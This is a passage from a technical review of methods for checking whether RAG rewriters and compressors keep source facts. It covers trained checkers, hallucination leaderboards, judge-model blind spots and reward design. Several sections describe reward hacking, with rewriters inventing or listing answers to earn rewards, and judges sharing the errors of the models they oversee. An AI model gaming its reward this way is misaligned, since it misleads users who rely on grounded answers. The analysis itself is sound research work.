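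The checker in *InFi-Check* gives more detail. For each sentence it produces the relevant evidence from the document, the type of error if there is one, an explanation and a corrected version. The researchers made its training data by starting with accurate claims and having a language model plant one error at a time, in nine different ways. Several of these resemble the rewriting errors described earlier:

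- Turning a prediction into a fact, as when "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew".
- Merging two sentences and giving both actions to one person.
- Shortening a phrase until it means something else, as when "net revenue attributable to the parent company" becomes "net revenue".
- Reversing a cause and its effect.

The researchers used the resulting 15,660 examples to train two 8-billion-parameter models, one based on Llama 3.1 and one on Qwen 3. The Llama version scored 90.9% on the researchers' own benchmark when it worked sentence by sentence and wrote out its evidence, explanation and correction. The same base model scored 20.6% when it did none of this.

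The best general-purpose model on that benchmark, GPT-4o, scored 64.7%. The score is the average accuracy over the error types, and a checker gets credit only for naming the right type. GPT-4o didn't correctly label any of the reversed or altered links between statements, though it may have detected that they contained an error.

The trained checkers' lead over general models depends heavily on the kind of errors in the test. When a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, planted the errors, the two trained checkers fell to about 81%, while the best general model scored 45%. On FRANK, where people had labelled real errors in machine-written summaries, the Qwen version scored 77.2% and GPT-5 76.5%. The scoring on FRANK only distinguished right from wrong, which is easier for a general model. Even so, the trained checkers seem to be best at finding errors like those in their training data and to have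 only a small advantage on naturally occurring errors.

The researchers also compared checkers on six benchmarks where the only task is to judge whether a document supports a claim. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a checker can't do well by approving every claim. MediaSum and MeetingBank, shown separately, contain summaries of interviews and meetings and are probably the closest of the six to rewritten passages.

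| Checker | Average of six | MediaSum | MeetingBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.9 | 80.2 | 87.6 |
| o3 | 84.8 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.7 | 85.4 | 84.0 |
| *InFi-Check*, Qwen version | 83.7 | 80.4 | 78.5 |
| MiniCheck | 81.4 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| AlignScore | 80.5 | 75.8 | 76.5 |
| FactCG | 80.3 | 79.1 | 71.9 |
| *InFi-Check*, Llama version | 77.5 | 73.5 | 65.8 |

In this 2026 comparison, MiniCheck is still the best of the older specialised checkers, and the Qwen version of the new checker is slightly better. Both perform worse than GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, so the main reason to use a trained checker is its lower cost. Checking all 519 examples in the *InFi-Check* benchmark cost about $4 with either trained model and about $24 with GPT-5.

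Speed is a bigger obstacle. The trained checkers took 34 to 38 seconds per example because they generate long outputs, and the commercial models took around 50 seconds. Someone waiting for an answer won't accept that delay on every question, but it is fine for checking a sample of rewrites overnight. MiniCheck generates far less text because it gives only a single verdict, but the operator then has to find the error.

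### Error rates for summaries by leading models

The best-known error rates for large models come from summarisation tests. Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs one of the main leaderboards. In the version it launched in late 2025, each model summarises more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

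Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and much more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Vectara doesn't establish why. The reason may be that models trained to reason draw more inferences, which the test's instructions forbid. Rates were generally higher for longer and more complex articles.

These percentages are the share of summaries with at least one detected error, not the share of facts that are wrong. If a summary contains ten facts and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. A model with a 10% error rate may therefore get about 99% of its facts right.

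Error rates vary with the judge model used. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced FaithJudge, a judge model that is given examples of errors people have labelled in other models' responses to the same article. It agreed with human verdicts noticeably more often than earlier automatic methods did. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists error rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.9% for GPT-4.1, 15.9% for GPT-4o and 20.7% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The rewriter that Li, Hua and colleagues used is of the same family and size as this Qwen model.

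*The FACTS Leaderboard*, from Google, includes a grounding test that counts a response as accurate only if it fulfils the user's request and is fully supported by the supplied document. GPT-4.1 scored 45.6%, a failure rate of 54.4%, compared with a hallucination rate of 11.9% under FaithJudge. Part of this gap comes from responses that were faithful but didn't do what the user asked. Among the eight models with the highest overall scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on grounding with 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%.

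All these figures are for models from 2025 or earlier, which are no longer the leading ones. They also don't show a steady improvement that we could extrapolate to newer models, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse on grounding than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Summarising an article is also a different task from rewriting passages for a question. Vectara's prompt contains no question, so a false assumption in one, like the one that turned Elsa Marr's comedy into a drama, can't affect the summary. The prompt gives the model only one article, so the model doesn't have to merge several documents. It also limits the summary to a fifth of the original length and includes the instructions "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge."

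In other ways the summarising test is harder. Its articles are often much longer than a set of retrieved passages, and the summaries are also longer, so they contain more facts that could be wrong. A rewriter that outputs two sentences has fewer chances to make a mistake, but those sentences are supposed to contain the answer. These leaderboards don't show whether a model's error rate would rise or fall if it were rewriting passages for a question. FaithJudge is closer to this use than Vectara's test, because some of its tasks involve answering a query from an article.

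### How many flagged rewrites are actually wrong

Even a fairly accurate check can raise more false alarms than correct ones, because most rewrites usually keep the facts unchanged. In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 rewrites, and 100 of them change a fact. A check that catches 80% of the changed rewrites and wrongly flags 10% of the unchanged ones would raise 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones.

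| | Changed | Unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The check flags 17% of the rewrites, but only 80 of the 170 flags (47%) are correct. It also gives 20 false approvals (2% of all rewrites), in which it accepts a rewrite that changed the meaning.

The share of flags that are correct depends strongly on how common errors are. If only 1% of rewrites changed the meaning, the same check would flag 107 out of 1,000, and only 8 of those flags would be correct. A high rate of false alarms also lowers the share. If 10% of rewrites changed the meaning and the check wrongly flagged 25% of the others, it would flag 305 out of 1,000, and 80 of those flags would be correct.

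How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged rewrite. If the system gives the reader the source passages instead, a false alarm uses some extra tokens. If a person has to review each flagged rewrite, more than half of that work is wasted in the first example.

The same arithmetic applies to published error rates. Let p be the share of rewrites that are really changed, d the share of changed rewrites that the check catches, and f the share of unchanged rewrites that it wrongly flags. The share that it flags is

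F = p·d + (1 − p)·f

and solving for p gives

p = (F − f) / (d − f)

In the example, this gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, which matches the 10% that were actually changed. Reporting the 17% flagged as the system's error rate would overstate it by 70%.

EffComp's results allow a rough correction of this kind. Suppose all of the 25% reported for copied sentences are false alarms, and the judges have the same false-alarm rate on rewritten text. If they detect every real error, RECOMP's estimated error rate falls from 53% to (0.53 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 37%, and CompAct's falls from 34% to 12%. If they detect only 80% of real errors, the rates are about 51% and 16%.

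The assumption about false alarms is doubtful. Copied sentences may cause more false alarms than rewritten ones, because they are more likely to contain a "he" with no name attached, or fewer, because the judge can match them word for word. If the real false-alarm rate for rewritten text is lower than 25%, the corrected error rates should be higher. To measure d and f directly, researchers would have to label a few hundred rewrites from each system by hand and run the same judges on them.

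## Where faithfulness checks fail

A check with a high average detection rate can still miss almost every change of one kind. The checks that use the least compute miss single words that reverse a meaning, and judge models often pass a small change when the text around it has changed too. A check can also work as designed and still pass a wrong answer because it compares the answer with the wrong text.

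### Scores that reward similar wording

Some checks only measure how much two texts resemble each other. ROUGE-1, for example, counts the words they share. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) includes two sentences about a tennis final. In one, Renzo Furlan beats Thomas Johansson 6–3, 6–4, and in the other Johansson wins by the same score. The sentences contain the same words, so ROUGE-1 wrongly classes them as similar in meaning.

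An embedding score turns each text into a vector and compares the directions of the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

One kind of check converts the original passage and the rewrite into vectors and scores their similarity, with a score of 1 when the vectors point the same way. The operator picks a cutoff and accepts every rewrite that scores above it. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested such a check from a working system, with a cutoff of 0.60. The check accepted all 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. The 56 edits scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so no other cutoff would have separated them well.

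The reason is that a writer can reverse an instruction by changing one word, but has to change most of the words to restate it fully. In Frias's main test set, a reversal and its original had about 72% of their distinct words in common, while a full, faithful restatement and its original had about 6%. Negation can even raise the score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences that differ only in "may" and "may very well", which score 0.96, and negating one of them raises the score to 0.98. BERTScore, which hardly changed in the compression experiments, has a similar weakness.

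When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept just as many of the original words, the two best embedding models gave the paraphrase the higher score 79% to 90% of the time. But real rewrites vary in how many words they keep, and the check did no better than chance on separately written texts when it used one of these models. Neither did an off-the-shelf entailment model. The test sets are small and come from one project, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

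### One changed word in a reworded passage

Judge models read both texts, so they should do better than a similarity score. Kaliutau tested whether they detect a small change of meaning surrounded by harmless changes. The study planted one change of meaning in each of 80 short passages from a public collection of model-written text. Forty of these edits changed how possible or necessary something was said to be, 29 changed a frequency or quantity word ("often" to "always"), and 11 made a rough figure exact.

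In the first condition, everything except the altered sentence stayed the same. In the second, Gemma 4 31B reworded all the other sentences and kept the altered one word for word. The third used the same reworded passages but added a checklist to the judge's prompt. Each time, the judge compared the source with the altered passage and two controls, one that differed only in its heading and one that contradicted the source. The table shows how often four judges approved the altered passage, counting only usable verdicts.

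| Judge | Altered sentence only | Rest reworded | Rest reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with a usable verdict in both conditions, rewording raised false approvals by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. No judge approved an altered sentence in the original passage but rejected it in the reworded one. The checklist cut false approvals by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM. Of the 960 planned verdicts, 36 were missing, but no way of filling them in would reverse any of these effects.

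Gemma wrote the reworded passages and was also the most lenient judge. A preference for its own writing can't fully explain that leniency, because Gemma also approved 45% of the edits in passages it hadn't reworded, and DeepSeek approved almost as many of the reworded ones as Gemma did.

A changed word is probably harder to spot when most of the other words have changed too, but in at least one case the judge, DeepSeek, did spot it. The source said "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the edit changed "often" to "always". DeepSeek rejected the edit when the rest of the passage kept its original wording. It approved the edit when the passage was also reworded, even though its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". When the prompt included the checklist, DeepSeek rejected the reworded passage too and cited the change of frequency.

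The four judges gave 166 false approvals of reworded passages. In 26 of these, the judge's explanation contained both the original word and its replacement. Qwen accounted for 13 of the 26 and Gemma for none. This only roughly indicates how often a judge noticed the change and approved the passage anyway, because the words can appear for other reasons and the prompt asked for explanations of under 35 words.

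With the checklist, the judge has to check factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causes. It also has to reject any added or dropped claim, or any change in certainty, even if the gist is the same. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of directing the judge's attention from the effect of setting a stricter standard, though the stricter standard seems the more likely reason DeepSeek changed its verdict on "always".

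A review of 24 reworded passages found that 20 may contain a change of meaning besides the planted one. In one passage, the rewriter turned a tentative inference about galaxies' halos and filaments into a definite one. A judge with the checklist may have rejected some passages because of these unplanned changes, so the results don't show exactly how well it detects the planted changes.

The study also doesn't show how often the checklist rejects good rewrites. Its only harmless candidates differed from the source in their heading, and it included no valid full paraphrases. GLM accepted 74 of 78 heading changes without the checklist and 69 of 77 with it, which may be a small sign that the checklist is too strict. A RAG system's operator would also have to relax the rule against dropped claims, because summaries drop claims on purpose.

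All the reworded passages came from one rewriter, and the edits were planted, so the counts don't show how many changed passages a judge would miss in a working system. They do suggest that operators should test a judge on reworded passages, because GLM and Qwen would have looked almost perfect in a test with isolated edits.

### Metrics that react to harmless edits

A check can also give a lower score to a rewrite that keeps the original meaning. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six automatic metrics for this problem. GPT-4o edited summaries of 260 science-fiction stories, 351 legal judgments and 100 sets of computer-science papers in seven ways meant to preserve the facts. It paraphrased each summary, simplified it, shortened it, replaced words with synonyms, used a narrower vocabulary, introduced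 equivalent negations, or inserted an unrelated sentence from the source.

The sources averaged between about 6,100 and 14,700 tokens, too long for most of the metrics. The researchers therefore scored each summary sentence against snippets of the source, each made up of a similar sentence and its neighbouring text, and kept the best score. A summary's score was the average over its sentences. The table gives mean scores for the legal summaries, where the metrics were least stable.

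| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

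Paraphrasing barely changes MiniCheck and UniEval scores, but it lowers the average AlignScore from 0.52 to 0.38. With a cutoff of 0.45, an operator would accept the average original and reject the average paraphrase. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source raises five of the six scores, so a rewriter could score better by copying text that doesn't help answer the question.

The large drops after negation are harder to interpret. An entailment model classified 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradicting the original, compared with about 5% or less for every other edit. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a sentence can look contradictory by itself while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But in their example, negation turns a statement that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics into a statement that they do not. A good metric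 should give the negated version a lower score. The other six edits are therefore better evidence that the metrics react to wording.

An earlier study of short documents, *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024), also found that MiniCheck and UniEval react strongly to negation. Scores from QuestEval, another metric it tested, did not meaningfully improve when the factual errors in a summary were fixed.

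Scores also depend on the subject and on how much of the source the metric is given. MiniCheck's average score for the unedited summaries was 0.84 for the legal judgments, 0.56 for the stories and 0.32 for the research papers. Without human labels, we can't tell how much of this reflects real differences in faithfulness, but using one cutoff for all three would be risky. AlignScore's average for the legal summaries rose from 0.36 with only the matching source sentences to 0.64 with two more sentences on either side. Retrieved passages are usually much shorter than these sources, so the effect of how much source text is included should matter most for systems that condense many documents at once.

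### Errors that the judge and the rewriter share

A judge model may miss an error that matches its own prior knowledge. Suppose a passage says that a famous line usually credited to Mark Twain came from a lesser-known writer. If the rewriter credits Twain, a judge that learned the same misattribution may approve the rewrite.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied a simpler version of this conflict. They replaced a reference answer with a wrong one and asked 13 judge models to grade answers against it. The familiar, correct answer should then fail because it no longer matches the reference. On science questions with plausible replacements, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 still accepted the familiar answer 59% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 accepted it 37% of the time. GPT-4o and GPT-5 accepted it 6% and 4% of the time.

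GPT-4o more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting 40% of the answers that did match the replaced reference. GPT-5 almost never did this. In a faithfulness check, this mistake would mean flagging an accurate rewrite because the source is surprising. On Natural Questions, replacing the references with random ones lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 37.3 points under the standard prompt. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the drop to 22.5 points, and asking it to reason step by step slightly increased the drop to 40.3 points.

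These judges compared short answers, and a full source passage may be harder to ignore than a reference of a few words. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o tended to rely on its own knowledge when judging, and warns that stronger models may make the problem worse. That warning is based on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting text in other tasks, and GPT-5's results as a judge are more encouraging.

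A prompt can also let the judge use its prior knowledge. Under the faithfulness prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), an evaluation system for business question answering, the judge checks for support in the retrieved text but also counts common knowledge as supported. This avoids needlessly flagging trivial statements. But if a passage says Einstein was born in France and the rewrite says Germany, a judge following the prompt could approve the change.

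Choosing a judge from a different company may help less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models from different companies. When one of these models served as the judge, it marked shared wrong answers as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

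The study by Kim, Garg and colleagues used questions without a source text, so a judge that can read the source should do better than these numbers suggest. Using several judges still doesn't fully solve the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that an internally consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to detect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of judge made correlated errors when grading answers against a list of criteria.

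Tests with planted errors may overstate how often a judge model catches a rewriter's own errors. If a researcher changes a date at random, the judge is unlikely to have learned the false date in training. But when a rewriter replaces a correct fact in the passage with something false it learned in training, the judge is more likely to have learned the same error.

### Checking the answer against the rewritten text

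Many checks compare the answer with the context that the reader received. In a system with a rewriter, that context is the rewrite, so any error in it becomes part of the evidence the answer is checked against.

In the hypothetical film example, the rewriter described the comedy *The Borrowed Piano* as a drama. Combining the question with the reader's answer gives the claim that the film is a drama Elsa Marr directed in 1962.

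| Atomic fact | Checked against the rewrite | Checked against the source |
|---|---|---|
| Elsa Marr directed *The Borrowed Piano*. | Supported | Supported |
| The film dates from 1962. | Supported | Supported |
| The film is a drama. | Supported | Contradicted |
| Share supported | 3/3 | 2/3 |

The check against the rewrite finds the claim fully supported, and a better judge would agree. The check against the source finds the error, but only because the claim includes the word "drama" from the question. If the system checked only that Marr directed *The Borrowed Piano*, the claim would pass both checks.

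If the source d entails the rewrite d′, and d′ entails the answer a, then d entails a. Comparing a with d′ tests only whether d′ entails a. To show that d entails a, the operator also has to compare d′ with d, or else compare a directly with d.

Using the wrong text can also make a check reject a correct answer. If the reader knew the film and answered that it was a comedy, the rewrite would contradict that answer. A system that asks the reader to revise rejected answers could then turn a right answer into a wrong one. In a related result, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that a question-answering system's answers got worse on average when it revised them using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the source.

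In the same study, three judges checked claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. (Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported claims, and guessing gives 0.5.) The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it was less accurate without the source than the cheapest was with it.

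In one example, the question was how much it typically costs to build a second storey onto a home, and the system replied that the passages didn't allow an answer. A judge given only this reply flagged no errors in three separate runs. When also given the passages, it flagged that one of them included a range of prices per square foot. If a rewriter left out those prices, a judge that checked the reply against the rewrite would miss the error too, because the reply would be fully faithful to the rewrite.

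Even an accurate summary is a poor replacement for the source. Kumar and colleagues had the judge check news summaries against a correct reference summary instead of the article. Its balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than with neither text (0.565). They didn't test a reference summary that contained an error, which would presumably be worse. But the judge doesn't need the whole source. On answers from RAG systems, the judge found 98% of the errors it found with the full text when it was given only the most relevant 11%.

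## Training rewriters to stay faithful

Checks can catch some of a rewriter's mistakes, but training might prevent them. Several research groups have trained rewriters for RAG, and most reward a rewrite when the reader model answers correctly. A rewriter can earn that reward by supplying the answer from its own knowledge, so the reader model's scores can rise while the rewrites become less faithful.

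### A reward for the right answer

Cui, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, trained a compressor with 1.5 billion parameters, called CORE, by reinforcement learning. The compressor writes several summaries for each question, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. To produce the score, a 14-billion-parameter reader answers the question from the summary, and the program compares its answer with the reference:

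r = EM + α · F1

For a single answer, EM is either 1 or 0, and α is a weight of at most 1. The source passages don't appear in the formula, so two summaries that lead to the same answer get the same reward, even if the passages support only one of them.

Suppose the question is where Inês Valadar, the invented novelist, was born. The passages don't say, the reference answer is Coimbra, and the reader has no knowledge of its own. With α = 0.5, three possible rewrites earn these rewards:

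| Rewrite | Supported by the passages | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "The passages do not give Valadar's birthplace." | Yes | 0 |
| "Valadar was born in Coimbra." | No | 1.5 |
| "Valadar was born in Braga." | No | 0 |

The training penalizes a wrong guess no more than admitting that the information is missing. If the rewriter guesses right even one time in ten, guessing gets a higher reward on average, so the training encourages it.

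On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning raised CORE's share of exactly right answers from 34.2% to 41.0%, compared with 38.0% using the five full documents. Cui and colleagues measured only answer accuracy and length, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from remembered answers. A compressor trained only on Natural Questions still reached 32.2% on HotpotQA, close to the 33.0% for full documents, which suggests it did more than memorise answers. Cui and colleagues recommend adding a penalty for hallucinations in summarisation tasks, but their question-answering reward has none.

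In *Cmprsr*, Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues (2025) trained a compressor that shortens a text without seeing the question, so that an operator can reuse the result for different questions. They first rewarded it when another model could answer questions from the compressed text, and it learned to exploit this reward by listing many possible answers. They then rewarded it for how well the other model could reproduce a summary of the original text. This reward is tied to the source, but it covers only the details that the summary includes.

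*Thinking as Compression* (2026) also uses the reader's score as a reward, but gives zero to any rewrite that a rule flags as cheating, for example by stating the answer directly. Such a rule can probably catch "The answer is Coimbra", but is less likely to catch "Valadar, who was born in Coimbra, wrote the novel", which looks just like a faithful rewrite of a passage that gives her birthplace. Banning every mention of the answer wouldn't work either, because readers depend heavily on finding it in the rewrite, as Li, Hua and colleagues found. The training has to compare the rewrite with the passages to distinguish an answer they support from one the rewriter remembered.

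### How QREAM makes its training examples

QREAM, by Li, Mao and colleagues, makes that comparison. A large "teacher" model produces several rewrites for each question, a filter picks the best, and a small "student" model learns to imitate those.

1. The researchers take four questions from the training data that have nothing to do with the target question. A model writes a background document for each one from memory. These documents serve as examples of style.
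2. The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter model, sees the four examples, the target question and the five retrieved passages. It rewrites the passages in the style of the examples.
3. It rewrites the result twice more. In these rounds it sees only the first 100 tokens of its previous rewrite, without the source passages.
4. A reader answers the question from each of the three rewrites. The filter rejects a rewrite if the reader's answer doesn't contain the reference answer.
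5. The remaining rewrites get a score for the answer and a score for fidelity. The one with the highest average becomes a training example. If the filter has rejected all three, the question is left out.
6. A student with 1 billion parameters learns to produce the chosen rewrites directly from the question and the source passages.

The third step is risky, as repeated summarizing always is, because if the first rewrite changes a name, later rounds have no correct version to consult. The filter limits the damage by comparing all three candidates with the original passages. The student avoids the problem in use because it reads the passages and rewrites them only once. Answering a question from Natural Questions took 0.18 seconds with the student, compared with 2.41 seconds with the teacher and 0.16 seconds with no rewriter.

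The fidelity score is the share of atomic facts in the rewrite that the passages support. The total is

S_total = ½ (S_perf + S_fact)

where S_perf is the F1 of the reader's answer and S_fact is the fidelity score. Only the answer check can reject a rewrite outright. There is no minimum for fidelity, and a high answer score can make up for a low one. In an invented case, the reader answers exactly right from a rewrite with three supported facts out of five, for a total of (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.80. From a fully supported rewrite, the reader gives the right name with some extra words and gets an F1 of 0.5, for a total of (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. The filter picks the less faithful rewrite.

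The answer check can catch an error that barely lowers the fidelity score. The rewrite that named Edwin Tarrow as the author of *The Ferryman's Ledger* had six supported facts out of seven, so its fidelity score would be high, but the answer check would reject it. A correct answer from the rewriter's memory is harder to stop because it would pass the answer check. If it is the only unsupported fact among seven, it lowers the total by just 0.07.

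### What each filter contributes

Li and colleagues measured faithfulness as well as answer accuracy. They split each text into atomic facts and had GPT-4o check each fact against the retrieved passages. Averaged over four benchmarks, 33.7% of the facts had no support in the passages when a model wrote the document from the question alone, compared with 13.8% in the teacher's rewrites and 9.2% in the student's.

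A rate of 9.2% is still high for a system that people rely on for facts. With seven facts per rewrite, about half of all rewrites would contain at least one unsupported fact if errors were independent. The real proportion is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same rewrites. Some unsupported facts are true, and some are irrelevant to the answer.

To test the filter's effect, the researchers trained versions of the student on rewrites selected in different ways. The reader was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

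| Selection of training examples | Average F1 | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 47.8 | 14.8% |
| Answer check only | 48.9 | 13.5% |
| Fidelity check only | 48.2 | 12.0% |
| Both checks | 49.4 | 9.2% |

The reader's average F1 was 45.9 with the original passages. Even the unfiltered student improved on that, so it would have looked successful from answer scores alone, but about one in seven of its facts had no support.

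Li and colleagues argue that checking only the answer encourages hallucination, because the check accepts any rewrite that leads to the right answer string. In their results, however, the answer check alone slightly reduced unsupported facts, from 14.8% to 13.5%. That check only chose among three finished rewrites, whereas reinforcement learning can encourage hallucination much more strongly, because the rewriter keeps producing new text and adjusting to whatever earns a reward.

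Both checks together work much better than the fidelity check alone, possibly because the answer check drops questions for which no rewrite led to the right answer. The passages for those questions were probably often irrelevant, and a student trained on them would learn to turn irrelevant passages into text that seems to address the question. The study doesn't test this explanation.

Another weakness of the 9.2% figure is that the filter and the final evaluation use the same procedure, which splits the rewrite into facts and asks a model whether the passages support each one. Errors that this procedure tends to miss can pass through the filter into the training data and then go uncounted in the evaluation. Invented causal links are one example, because splitting a rewrite into facts can hide them. Using a different checker, or having people compare a sample of rewrites with the passages,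 would give a more independent estimate.

Answers improved most on questions that need several documents. The student raised F1 from 38.7 to 44.9 on HotpotQA and from 26.8 to 34.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA. F1 rose only 0.9 points on Natural Questions and fell slightly on TriviaQA, from 70.8 to 70.5. With GPT-5 mini as the reader, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 45.4% on HotpotQA and from 43.8% to 46.6% on Natural Questions.

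Rewarding a rewriter for faithfulness alone would create a different problem, because a rewrite with one trivial, supported fact gets a perfect fidelity score but doesn't help the reader. QREAM's answer check protects against this. When *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) used such a reward to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to write answers, the share of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. In a rewriter, the copying would matter less than the shrinking, since a rewriter's job is to pass on what the source contains.

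### Examples written from the target question

QREAM takes its style examples from unrelated questions because examples based on the target question hurt the results. When the model wrote examples from the target question itself, the reader did worse than with the raw passages, and adding more examples made the results even worse.

Suppose the question is who wrote *The Ferryman's Ledger*. A model that has to write a background document from memory may guess Tarrow. When this document is placed in the rewriter's prompt next to the source passages, the rewriter may take the author from it, because it is on topic, well written, and answers the question directly. An example about the dog in *Tom and Jerry* may also contain errors, but none that could answer a question about the novel.

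Li and colleagues consider this kind of contamination the likely cause, but they compared the reader's scores and didn't report how many false facts moved from the examples into the rewrites. Rewriting without any examples also gave worse results than using the raw passages, so the model did need to see the style. A rewriter's prompt shouldn't include model-written text about the same question unless the operator wants the rewriter to use it as a source.

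### R2U and the missing source

R2U, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, tries to avoid the shortcut of simply writing down the answer. Its goal is to find the rewrite d′ that makes the correct answer a most probable:

maximise P(a | q, d′)

A rewriter given the answer could rewrite passages well by sampling from P(d′ | q, d, a), the distribution of rewrites given the question, the source and the answer. But Kim and colleagues warn that a rewriter trained with access to the answer could just encode it in the text. They instead use the reasoning of a large model, which often restates the relevant parts of the documents when it works through a question step by step. R2U treats these restatements as rewrites.

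The probability that the large model produces both d′ and a can be written in two ways:

P(d′ | q, d, a) · P(a | q, d) = P(a | q, d′, d) · P(d′ | q, d)

Kim and colleagues then assume that the source adds almost nothing once the rewrite is available:

P(a | q, d′, d) ≈ P(a | q, d′)

With this assumption, dividing both sides by P(a | q, d) gives

P(d′ | q, d, a) ≈ P(d′ | q, d) · P(a | q, d′) / P(a | q, d)

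The last fraction compares how likely the answer is given the rewrite with how likely it is given the original documents. A rewrite gets more weight if it makes the answer more likely.

The assumption is reasonable for a rewrite that keeps everything relevant to the answer, but it fails for a distorted one. In the *Ferryman's Ledger* example, the source names Valadar and the rewrite names Tarrow. A reader with only the rewrite might give "Valadar" a probability of 0.02. With both texts, it would see the conflict and might give "Valadar" 0.60. The source adds a great deal here because the rewrite has lost the name Valadar.

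Remembered answers also distort the weighting. If the passages don't mention Valadar's birthplace, the reader might give "Coimbra" a probability of 0.10 when given the passages and 0.95 when given a rewrite that adds it. The fraction is then 9.5, so the unsupported addition gets a high weight.

When Kim and colleagues tested the assumption on HotpotQA, giving the reader model the original passages as well as the rewrite raised exact match by only 0.1 points and F1 by 0.9. But the exact-match figure is a net gain, so it would be the same if the originals corrected 30 answers in every 1,000 and spoiled 29.

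The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 produces the training data by rewriting one retrieved document at a time. It can consult the other documents to clarify the one it is rewriting, but the prompt restricts it to retrieved content. The model then answers the question, and the researchers discard the answer so that it doesn't leak into the training text. They train a 3-billion-parameter student model on rewrites for about 36,000 web-search questions.

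In a second stage, the student learns from pairs of rewrite sets, one that led the reader to a perfect answer and one that led it to an answer with an F1 of 0. Kim and colleagues criticise earlier systems for relying on this kind of signal, since a reader can reach the right answer through flawed steps. Their second stage has the same weakness because it doesn't check the rewrites that led to perfect answers against the documents.

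The prompt lets the large model return a fixed marker instead of a rewrite if a document contains nothing relevant. This seems valuable for faithfulness, because a model that must always produce useful text may invent it. The researchers tested the prompt as a whole and the training stages, but not this instruction separately, so its effect is unknown.

A module between search and reader can easily make answers worse, as the comparison with other systems shows. The table gives F1 scores with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reader. AmbigQA is a set of ambiguous questions. EXIT and Provence remove irrelevant text without rewording the rest.

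| System | AmbigQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw passages | 64.4 | 63.8 | 52.0 | 20.2 | 50.1 |
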